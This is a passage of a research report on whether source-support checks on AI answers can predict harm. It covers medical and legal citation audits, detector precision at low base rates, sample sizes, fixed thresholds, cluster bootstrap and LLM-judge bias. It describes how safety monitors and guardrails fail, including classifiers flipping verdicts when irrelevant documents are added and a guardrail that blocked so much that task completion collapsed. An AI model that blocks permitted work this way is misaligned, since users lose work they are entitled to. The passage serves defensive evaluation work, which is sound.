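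A psychiatrist and a psychologist certified in the therapy reviewed the results. Some models answered all the control questions correctly, but none got every reasoning question right. Many gave answers that allowed a therapist to give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists typically give no specific feedback then, although they may comment on how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting was legible.

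The reviewers thought a model could fail this question and still respond appropriately in a real session. An expert's judgment that an answer is wrong is therefore not enough to label the answer harmful.

A language model judge also scored how well the retrieved text supported each model's reasoning. This score was a poor guide to accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest support score, 0.90, but got only 60% of the yes/no questions right. A small DeepSeek model scored 0.88 but got 22% of the multiple-choice questions and none of the yes/no questions right. Answers had to match exactly, so bad formatting might explain the DeepSeek result, and 33 questions are too few for firm conclusions. But when the reasoning repeats the guideline's words, a judge could easily miss a wrong inference from them.

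### How many answers a support check would flag

Omissions and misapplied guidelines limit how many harmful answers a check can catch. Audits suggest that the check would also flag a great many answers, which affects its usefulness.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, who are a different team from NOHARM's, audited medical answers with a pipeline called SourceCheckup. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), describes the steps:

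1. GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page.
2. The model under test answers it and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into statements, and the pipeline downloads the sources.
4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source.

A statement counts as supported if any source in the answer supports it, even if the model cited that source for something else. An answer counts as fully supported only if all its statements are. In the earlier version, three doctors checked 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's verdict matched their majority view 88% of the time, higher than the doctors' average agreement with each other.

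The 2025 paper covers seven models and 800 questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. All of these models are out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

The two GPT-4o figures also suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. In the earlier version, a sample of 72 answers contained 330 statements, or about 4.6 each. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, only about 19% of answers of that length would be fully supported (0.7^4.6). The actual share was just over half, so some of the remaining answers must have contained several unsupported statements. Counting the unsupported statements in each answer might help reviewers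 decide which answers to read first.

Flagging every answer with an unsupported statement would give poor precision for severe harm. Suppose a checker flags half of all answers, and 2.9% of answers contain a severe error, the rate for the safest tool in NOHARM. Even if all of those errors were in the flagged half, only about 6% of flagged answers would contain one (2.9 / 50).

Long research reports are worse still. DeepTRACE, an audit led by Pranav Narayanan Venkit at Salesforce, ran 303 queries through public search and deep-research products, which write long reports from many web pages. According to a news report, *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, between a quarter and nearly half of the statements in search modes were unsupported, as were 97.5% in one deep-research configuration. A rule that flags any unsupported statement would flag nearly every report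 from that configuration, and would not detect other weaknesses, such as the shared origins that the audit of Tencent's assistant found.

### How serious unsupported statements are

Few studies grade unsupported statements by severity. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies by Bednarczyk and colleagues. In that review, hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on the task and evaluation method, and 44% of hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Only one of the studies analysed risks to patients, so the 44% figure is probably based on very little data.

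Taken at face value, this result means that even a perfect hallucination detector would be right at most 44% of the time if its flags were meant to identify statements that could affect care. It would be right less often about actual injury, since a clinician might notice the error or the changed treatment might do no harm.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 emergency visits, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 both invented and omitted clinically relevant information, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. This is compatible with the 44% figure, because a low average can include a few very dangerous errors among many trivial ones.

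Scoring support and harm separately is difficult. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* has separate scales for groundedness and clinical safety, but it gives an answer the lowest groundedness score if it contains a factual error that could directly harm the patient, so the two scores would be correlated by design. Under one rule that is useful for source checks, an answer can make a clinically defensible inference beyond the stated facts without failing on groundedness, as long as it qualifies the inference appropriately. The rubric has not yet been tested for agreement between raters.

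### Legal citations that don't support the answer

In law, an answer can link to a real case and still misstate what the court decided. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial research tools on 202 preregistered queries. They checked the answers by hand and counted one as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it. A correct answer with no citation for its key claims counted as incomplete, as did a refusal.

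| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Another rater, using only the written instructions, relabelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original labels 85.4% of the time (kappa of 0.77). The tests took place in spring 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a newer version of its tool, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The types of error are more useful, because some are easier than others to detect by comparing the answer with the cited case.

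| What the tool wrote | What was wrong | Would a support check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Robers v. United States* established that returned collateral counts as returned loan money | The Supreme Court held the opposite | Probably, because the text contradicts the claim |
| A court recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the game *Second Life* | The court was describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner | Only if the checker notices who made the statement |
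| A Missouri law makes camping on state land a misdemeanour | The cited case struck the law down | Perhaps not, because the case also describes the law |
| The "undue burden" standard applies to abortion restrictions | The Supreme Court had overruled the case behind that standard | Probably not, because the cited case describes the standard |

The last example comes from a trial run and isn't included in the rates. The cited case was real and still valid, but its description of the law was out of date. Magesh and colleagues class the answer as incorrect, and therefore a hallucination, because it misstates current law. Most support checkers would mark it as supported, so the 17% to 33% rates are not the share of answers such a checker would flag. The rates also don't measure harm, since the study didn't grade errors by how seriously they might affect a client.

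Westlaw's tool also stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and suppressed any case marked as overruled. A checker that examines only cited statements would miss these claims. Treating every uncited legal claim as unsupported would catch them, but it would also flag correct answers that only lack a citation.

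## What a test of the signal against harm must include

The expert reviews graded answers for harm, accuracy or support, but none recorded both a support score and a separate harm label for each answer. A study with both measures could show directly whether the poorly supported answers are the harmful ones.

Medical researchers have an established way to evaluate a quick blood test. They compare its results with a slower, more reliable diagnosis of the same patients. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out the minimum that such a study should report when the test uses AI. A source check can be evaluated the same way, with outputs in place of patients, the support score in place of the blood test, and the harm label in place of the diagnosis.

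The comparison doesn't cover everything, so some of the requirements below are inferences from the weaknesses of existing studies.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Harm labels independent of the support score | Guidelines for diagnostic tests |
| A large enough sample of unsafe outputs | Standard formula for diagnostic tests |
| Enough outputs in all four cells of the support-by-safety table | Inference |
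| A threshold fixed in advance | Guidelines for diagnostic tests |
| New domains and new models in the test set | Published tests of other detectors |
| Separate results for harmful error and prohibited content | Inference, with some published support |
| Comparison with a safety classifier that can't see the sources | Inference |
| A run with irrelevant sources | Inference from experiments on guardrails |
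| Resampling by question | Published statistical advice |
| A check on the judge's errors | Published statistical advice |

### Labelling harm separately

*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes an item on whether the people who made the diagnosis knew the result of the new test. This also matters for a source check, because reviewers who know that the checker flagged the advice to ask a pharmacist may look harder for a reason to call it unsafe. The score would then appear to predict harm partly because it had influenced the harm labels.

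It is safest to have one team label support and another label harm. The harm reviewers should judge safety using the user's question, the answer and their own expertise, not the retrieved passages alone, because a search that missed the kidney warning would make the plain "yes" look harmless. They also need to record omissions.

At least two people should label each output, and the study should state in advance how disagreements will be handled. Dropping disputed outputs makes the test easier, since the remaining ones are the clearest cases. A language model can help find candidates for review, but using one to assign final labels is risky, since automated judges can be weak, as in the multi-turn study of conflicts.

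### Why rare harm makes most flags wrong

Precision, the share of flags that are right, follows from three numbers:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate).

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) measured recall and false positive rates for detectors of unsafe text and detectors of answers that strayed from retrieved documents. The second group included Lynx, which they tested on HaluBench. The score was the probability that the model gave to the label "FAIL" instead of "PASS".

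At its default threshold, the smaller version of Lynx (8 billion parameters) caught 82.9% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 17.3% of the good ones. When the threshold was tightened so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of the good answers, it caught 35.4% of the bad ones. If a detector with these rates checked 10,000 outputs, of which 200 were bad, it would catch about 166 bad outputs and wrongly flag about 1,695 good ones at the default threshold. At the tighter threshold, it would catch about 71 bad outputs and wrongly flag 98 good ones.

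| Threshold | Bad outputs flagged | Acceptable outputs flagged | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 166 | 1,695 | 1,861 | 9% |
| 1% false positive rate | 71 | 98 | 169 | 42% |

At the default threshold, a reviewer would read about ten false alarms for every real problem. The stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms, but the detector then misses 129 of the 200 bad outputs instead of 34. If half the outputs were bad, as in much of HaluBench, precision would be 83% at the default threshold and 97% at the stricter one. Results on a benchmark with that many bad answers are therefore a poor guide to how the detector would perform in ordinary use.

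These rates are for unsupported answers, not harmful ones. Chegini and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to count an answer as faithful even if it is incomplete, so the plain "yes" would be counted as faithful. Recall for harm could be much lower than 82.9%, which would also lower precision.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On the RAGTruth portion, where models made the errors naturally, recall at a 1% false positive rate was only 6.9%. If 200 of 10,000 outputs were bad, about 14 of 112 flags would be correct, a precision of 12%. The default threshold would give about 11% on the same data, so tightening it would miss most of the bad outputs and barely improve precision.

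### Reasoning before the verdict

Chegini and colleagues tested one version of each detector that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and another that gave the verdict immediately. The Lynx figures above come from the version with reasoning.

| Detector | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% false positives with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
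| Lynx-8B (unsupported answers) | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B (unsupported answers) | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| QwQ-32B (unsupported answers) | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained for the task (unsafe text) | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |

Reasoning made the detectors more accurate overall but worse at the strict threshold. It seems to push scores towards 0 or 1, including wrong scores, and no threshold can separate false alarms from real problems when both score equally high. In one false alarm, a user asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The detector initially gave the request a 9% chance of being unsafe. By the end of its reasoning, which had moved on to scams and get-rich-quick schemes, it gave a 99% chance.

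One exception was questions about COVID-19, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the bad answers at the strict threshold with reasoning and 26.6% without, because its reasoning led to few false alarms on that dataset. Averaging the scores from the two modes worked best overall and raised QwQ-32B's recall at the strict threshold to 58.0%.

How a detector expresses its score also matters. When QwQ-32B was asked to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, its recall at the strict threshold dropped to zero on several sets of unsafe text. Many support checkers ask a language model for a verdict or a rating, so a validation study should choose the scoring method beforehand and report recall at the false positive rate that users would tolerate.

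### How many outputs to label

The number of unsafe outputs determines how precisely a study can estimate recall. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval:

unsafe outputs needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / margin².

If the expected recall is 80%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246, harmful cases. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* gives a similar number, 264, for a medical test with the same target.

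At a base rate of 2%, researchers would need about 12,300 random outputs to find 246 unsafe ones (246 / 0.02). If a specialist spent five minutes on each, labelling would take more than 1,000 hours, even with one reviewer per output. If the checker had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the outputs would divide up as follows, with flagged outputs counted as unsupported:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
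|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | 11,933 | 49 |
| **Unsupported** | 121 | 197 |

Nearly all the effort would go into supported, safe answers. Only 49 outputs would be supported but unsafe, which are the cases the check misses. With so few, an estimate of the share that are omissions could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction.

The standard intervals, which are based on the normal distribution, are also unreliable for small cells like this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. An empty cell doesn't prove that such outputs never occur. If none of 50 outputs has a particular problem, the true rate could still be about 6%.

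### Enriched sampling

In enriched sampling, researchers label more of the outputs that are likely to be unsafe. They find more unsafe outputs per hour of work, but the labelled sample no longer has the same mix of outputs as ordinary use.

Suppose an assistant has produced 100,000 answers, of which 2,000 are unsafe. One tenth of all the answers concern medicines for people with a chronic illness, and this high-risk group contains 1,800 of the unsafe answers. Reviewers label 1,500 answers from the high-risk group and 4,500 from the rest.

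| Group | Answers labelled | Unsafe answers found | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | Each labelled answer stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 1,500 | 270 | 243 | 123 | 6.7 answers |
| Other | 4,500 | 10 | 4 | 45 | 20 answers |

The reviewers find 280 unsafe answers. A random sample would need about twice as many labels to find 246. To estimate how the checker would perform on all 100,000 answers, the researchers have to multiply each count by the number in the last column.

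| Measure | In the labelled sample | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Recall | 88% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 60% | 50% |

Precision and the base rate always need this correction, and recall and the false positive rate need it here because the checker does better in one group than in the other. The uncertainty is also greater than one would expect from 280 unsafe answers, because the estimate for the low-risk group depends on only ten.

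The sample must contain some randomly chosen outputs from every group, including outputs that the checker passes. If reviewers label only flagged answers, they can measure precision but can't see what the checker missed.

Enrichment can also help fill the four cells. For instance, researchers could sample more answers that omit a warning in the retrieved text, to find more that are supported but unsafe. They could also construct answers to fill a cell, but the study should report these separately, because weighting cannot make invented errors representative of natural ones.

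### Fixing the threshold first

A detector can look more accurate than it is if researchers choose its threshold after seeing the test results. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, written for dental research, warns of this and recommends that researchers distinguish thresholds set in advance from exploratory ones. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* found that small studies can produce different "best" thresholds by chance, even when all their participants come from the same population.

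The remedy is to choose the threshold on separate data and then keep it fixed. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) did this with 100 examples before testing on 800 others. A hundred examples would be too few for a strict false positive rate, since a single acceptable output would account for one percentage point. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500 acceptable outputs, by the same formula as for recall. Small differences in this rate matter because, in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, a false positive rate of 2% instead of 1% would reduce precision from 42% to 27%.

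The recall figures from Chegini and colleagues are probably higher than a deployed detector would achieve. They appear to come from thresholds fitted to each test dataset, which isn't possible in deployment.

Researchers should also decide in advance what would count as success. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, a paper on diagnostic tests, describes requiring a test to meet minimum values for both recall and specificity (the share of acceptable cases that the test correctly passes). For example, a source check might have to catch at least half of the harmful answers while flagging no more than 1% of the acceptable ones. Without such a target, researchers could call almost any AUROC above 0.5 a positive result.

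### New domains and new models

A test set can contain new examples and still be too similar to the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a detector of malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.997 on new examples from its training datasets. The AUROC fell to 0.912 on datasets held out entirely from training.

Medical detectors can do much worse on data that differ from their training examples. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trained a hallucination detector for the medical model BioMistral-7B on artificial examples from PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. The detector's AUROC was 0.954 on more of the same examples, 0.737 on a second set from PubMedQA, and no better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions (0.474 and 0.499).

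Changing the model that wrote the answers can have the same effect. *CHORD* (2026) tested three kinds of detector that read a model's internal activity. Detectors trained on one model did well on that model but were nearly random on others of about the same size.

Source checks that use only text may transfer better, but their thresholds may not. *HalluScan* (2026) tuned thresholds in one domain and applied them in another. The share of answers with hallucinations was 93% in its scientific domain and 2.5% in its common-sense domain. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in similar domains, but only 0.06 on the common-sense questions.

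A validation study should exclude at least one whole domain and one model from training and threshold selection. For example, it could set the threshold on answers about heart disease and diabetes, then test it on answers about kidney disease from a different model. It should also hold out some source documents, because a checker tuned on questions about one guideline may have learned that guideline's wording.

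### Separate results for the two kinds of harm

An invented dose lowers the support score, while dangerous instructions copied from a source raise it. An average over harmful errors and prohibited content would therefore depend mostly on how many of each the test contains.

Suppose a support check has an AUROC of 0.8 for harmful error and 0.3 for prohibited content, measured against the same acceptable outputs. If 70% of the unsafe outputs are harmful errors, the combined AUROC is 0.65, which looks moderately useful. If only 30% are, it is 0.45, which looks useless. The checker is the same in both cases. (This is separate from the inflation that comes from pooling different tasks or models.)

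*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gives some evidence that detectors trained on one kind of violation don't transfer to others. Detectors trained on breaches of professional and other rules had an average AUROC of 0.552 on seven safety benchmarks. Those trained on the safety benchmarks averaged 0.476 on breaches of rules, and scored 0.294 for finance and 0.314 for law. Both of those scores are well below 0.5, so in finance and law the detectors usually ranked acceptable outputs as more suspicious than violations.

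The test needs a separate sample of about 246 unsafe outputs for each kind of harm to reach the same precision. For prohibited content, it also needs different acceptable outputs for comparison, such as answers to harmless chemistry questions, because answers to questions about medicines would make the task too easy.

### What the sources add

A support checker might detect harm without relying on the sources, by responding instead to features of the answer such as a confident tone or a large number of specific doses. Two controls can reveal this.

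The test must include a safety classifier that receives the question and the answer but not the sources, and that ideally uses the same underlying model as the source check. Suppose there are 100 unsafe answers. The classifier catches 50 and the source check catches 40, but the classifier already caught 35 of those 40. The source check therefore adds only five, along with some false alarms of its own. To compare the two fairly, the classifier's threshold should be loosened until it produces the same number of extra false alarms. If it then catches eight more unsafe answers, the source check isn't worth adding.

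A test must separate the effect of the evidence in the documents from the effect of adding text, because extra text can change a verdict even if it contains no useful evidence. Running the classifier with and without the documents doesn't separate the two. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five safety classifiers with harmless Wikipedia documents added to their input. The verdict on the same answer changed in 8.4% of cases on average, and 64% of a hand-checked sample of these changes were from right to wrong. For most of the classifiers, random documents caused only slightly fewer changes than relevant ones.

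The test must include a control in which the source check receives passages retrieved for a different question. Most factual claims should then count as unsupported, and the score's AUROC for detecting harm should fall sharply. It might not fall to 0.5, because a refusal makes few claims and so may still score well. But if the AUROC hardly changes, the score depends on the answer and not on the sources. A stricter version uses irrelevant passages on the same topic, such as the storage instructions for drug B, so that matching a few words isn't enough for a claim to count as supported.

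One experiment shows how misleading a result can be without such a control. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that carry out office tasks. (This team is different from the one that built the decision tree for cited answers.) Before each action, a guardrail predicted the consequences, blocked the action if it seemed risky, and gave the agent an explanation. The researchers then altered this feedback. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B, with both scores out of 100.

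| Feedback | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |

An irrelevant explanation might be that the workspace contains several folders and documents. Text like this raised the safety score by 3.46 points compared with the normal explanations, while task completion fell by 10.49 points. The safety improvement over having no guardrail therefore didn't depend on the content of the explanations.

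The guardrail still used its real risk judgement to decide which actions to block, so the experiment doesn't show that its predictions were worthless. Irrelevant explanations raised the safety score for GLM-5.3-Flash too, but lowered it for Gemini-3.7-Flash. Still, anyone comparing only the first two rows could easily have credited the explanations with the whole gain.

The same could happen if a source check sends flagged answers back for rewriting. The new answers may be safer only because they are vaguer, and irrelevant feedback might have the same effect. A study of rewriting therefore needs to measure whether the answers are still useful as well as safe. It also needs a run with irrelevant sources, which, like the no-planting control in the citation experiments, measures how much of the effect would have occurred anyway.

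### Resampling by question

Answers to the same question can be unsafe for the same reason. If the retriever misses a kidney warning, for example, most of ten answers to that question may be unsafe. Treating those answers as independent evidence makes the results look more certain than they are.

The usual solution is a cluster bootstrap. Researchers draw questions at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original test. Each time they draw a question, they include all its answers. They compute the AUROC or recall, repeat the process thousands of times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this method for repeated answers and for questions that share a passage.

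The effect of accounting for related items depends on how similar their answers are. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) resampled whole groups of related items and found that intervals became 11% to 27% wider, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), accounting for related items made standard errors up to three times as large.

Clustering also affects the number of labels a study needs. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for the inflation,

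design effect = 1 + ρ × (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the average number of items in a cluster and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If each question contributes five unsafe answers and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3. The study would then need about 738 unsafe answers, not 246, to estimate recall equally well. It is usually better to add questions than to collect more answers to the same ones. *GYROval* also cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters for methods of this kind, far more than the six scripts in the multi-turn study of conflicts.

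A single question is sometimes too small a unit for resampling. If 30 questions draw on one prescribing guide, an error in that guide affects them all, so they belong in one cluster. *MisleadQA* (2026) resampled 489 groups of items that shared a source, then repeated the analysis with 132 broader groups to check whether the choice of grouping affected the results.

### How judge errors bias the result

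Even a fairly accurate judge can give badly wrong results when harm is rare. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how the rate that a judge reports depends on its errors. Applied to harm labels, the formula is

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity),

where sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe outputs that it labels safe.

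Suppose 2% of outputs are unsafe and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It will report that 6.7% are unsafe, and only 27% of its "unsafe" labels will be right. If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. In the example, the correction recovers the true rate of 2%. But if the researchers mistakenly put the specificity at 94%, they get 0.8%, and at 96% they get 3.1%. They would need people to label about 1,800 safe outputs to estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, so using a judge would save much less work.

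Correcting the overall rate doesn't correct the AUROC, because the individual labels are still wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judge errors that are unrelated to the detector's score from those that are related to it. Unrelated errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5. With the judge in the example, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to score only about 0.61, because most of the outputs labelled unsafe are actually safe.

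If errors in the harm labels are related to the detector's score, they can make the detector look better or worse than it is. For example, a judge biased against unsupported statements might label advice to ask a pharmacist as unsafe, and a support checker that flagged the advice would then be counted as correct. Such related errors are especially likely when the same language model is both checker and judge.

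Answer length can cause the same problem. Santilli and colleagues compared eight ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, using seven automatic measures of whether its answers were correct. Some of these measures favoured short answers, which made counting the words or characters in an answer seem competitive. Length came last under language model judges, which agreed better with people. A long answer also has more chances to contain an unsupported claim, so a validation study should test answer length as a detector too. If length predicts the harm labels as well as the support score does, the sources may be contributing nothing.

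The judge's error rates can also differ between models. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, the judge Mistral Large was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Qwen 2.5 7B than from Gemma 3 12B. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen and 1.09 for Gemma, where 1 is no better than guessing. In one comparison, Fiedler used one model's error rates to correct the results for both, and the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A study that tests a source check on several models therefore needs human harm labels for each of them, including the held-out model.
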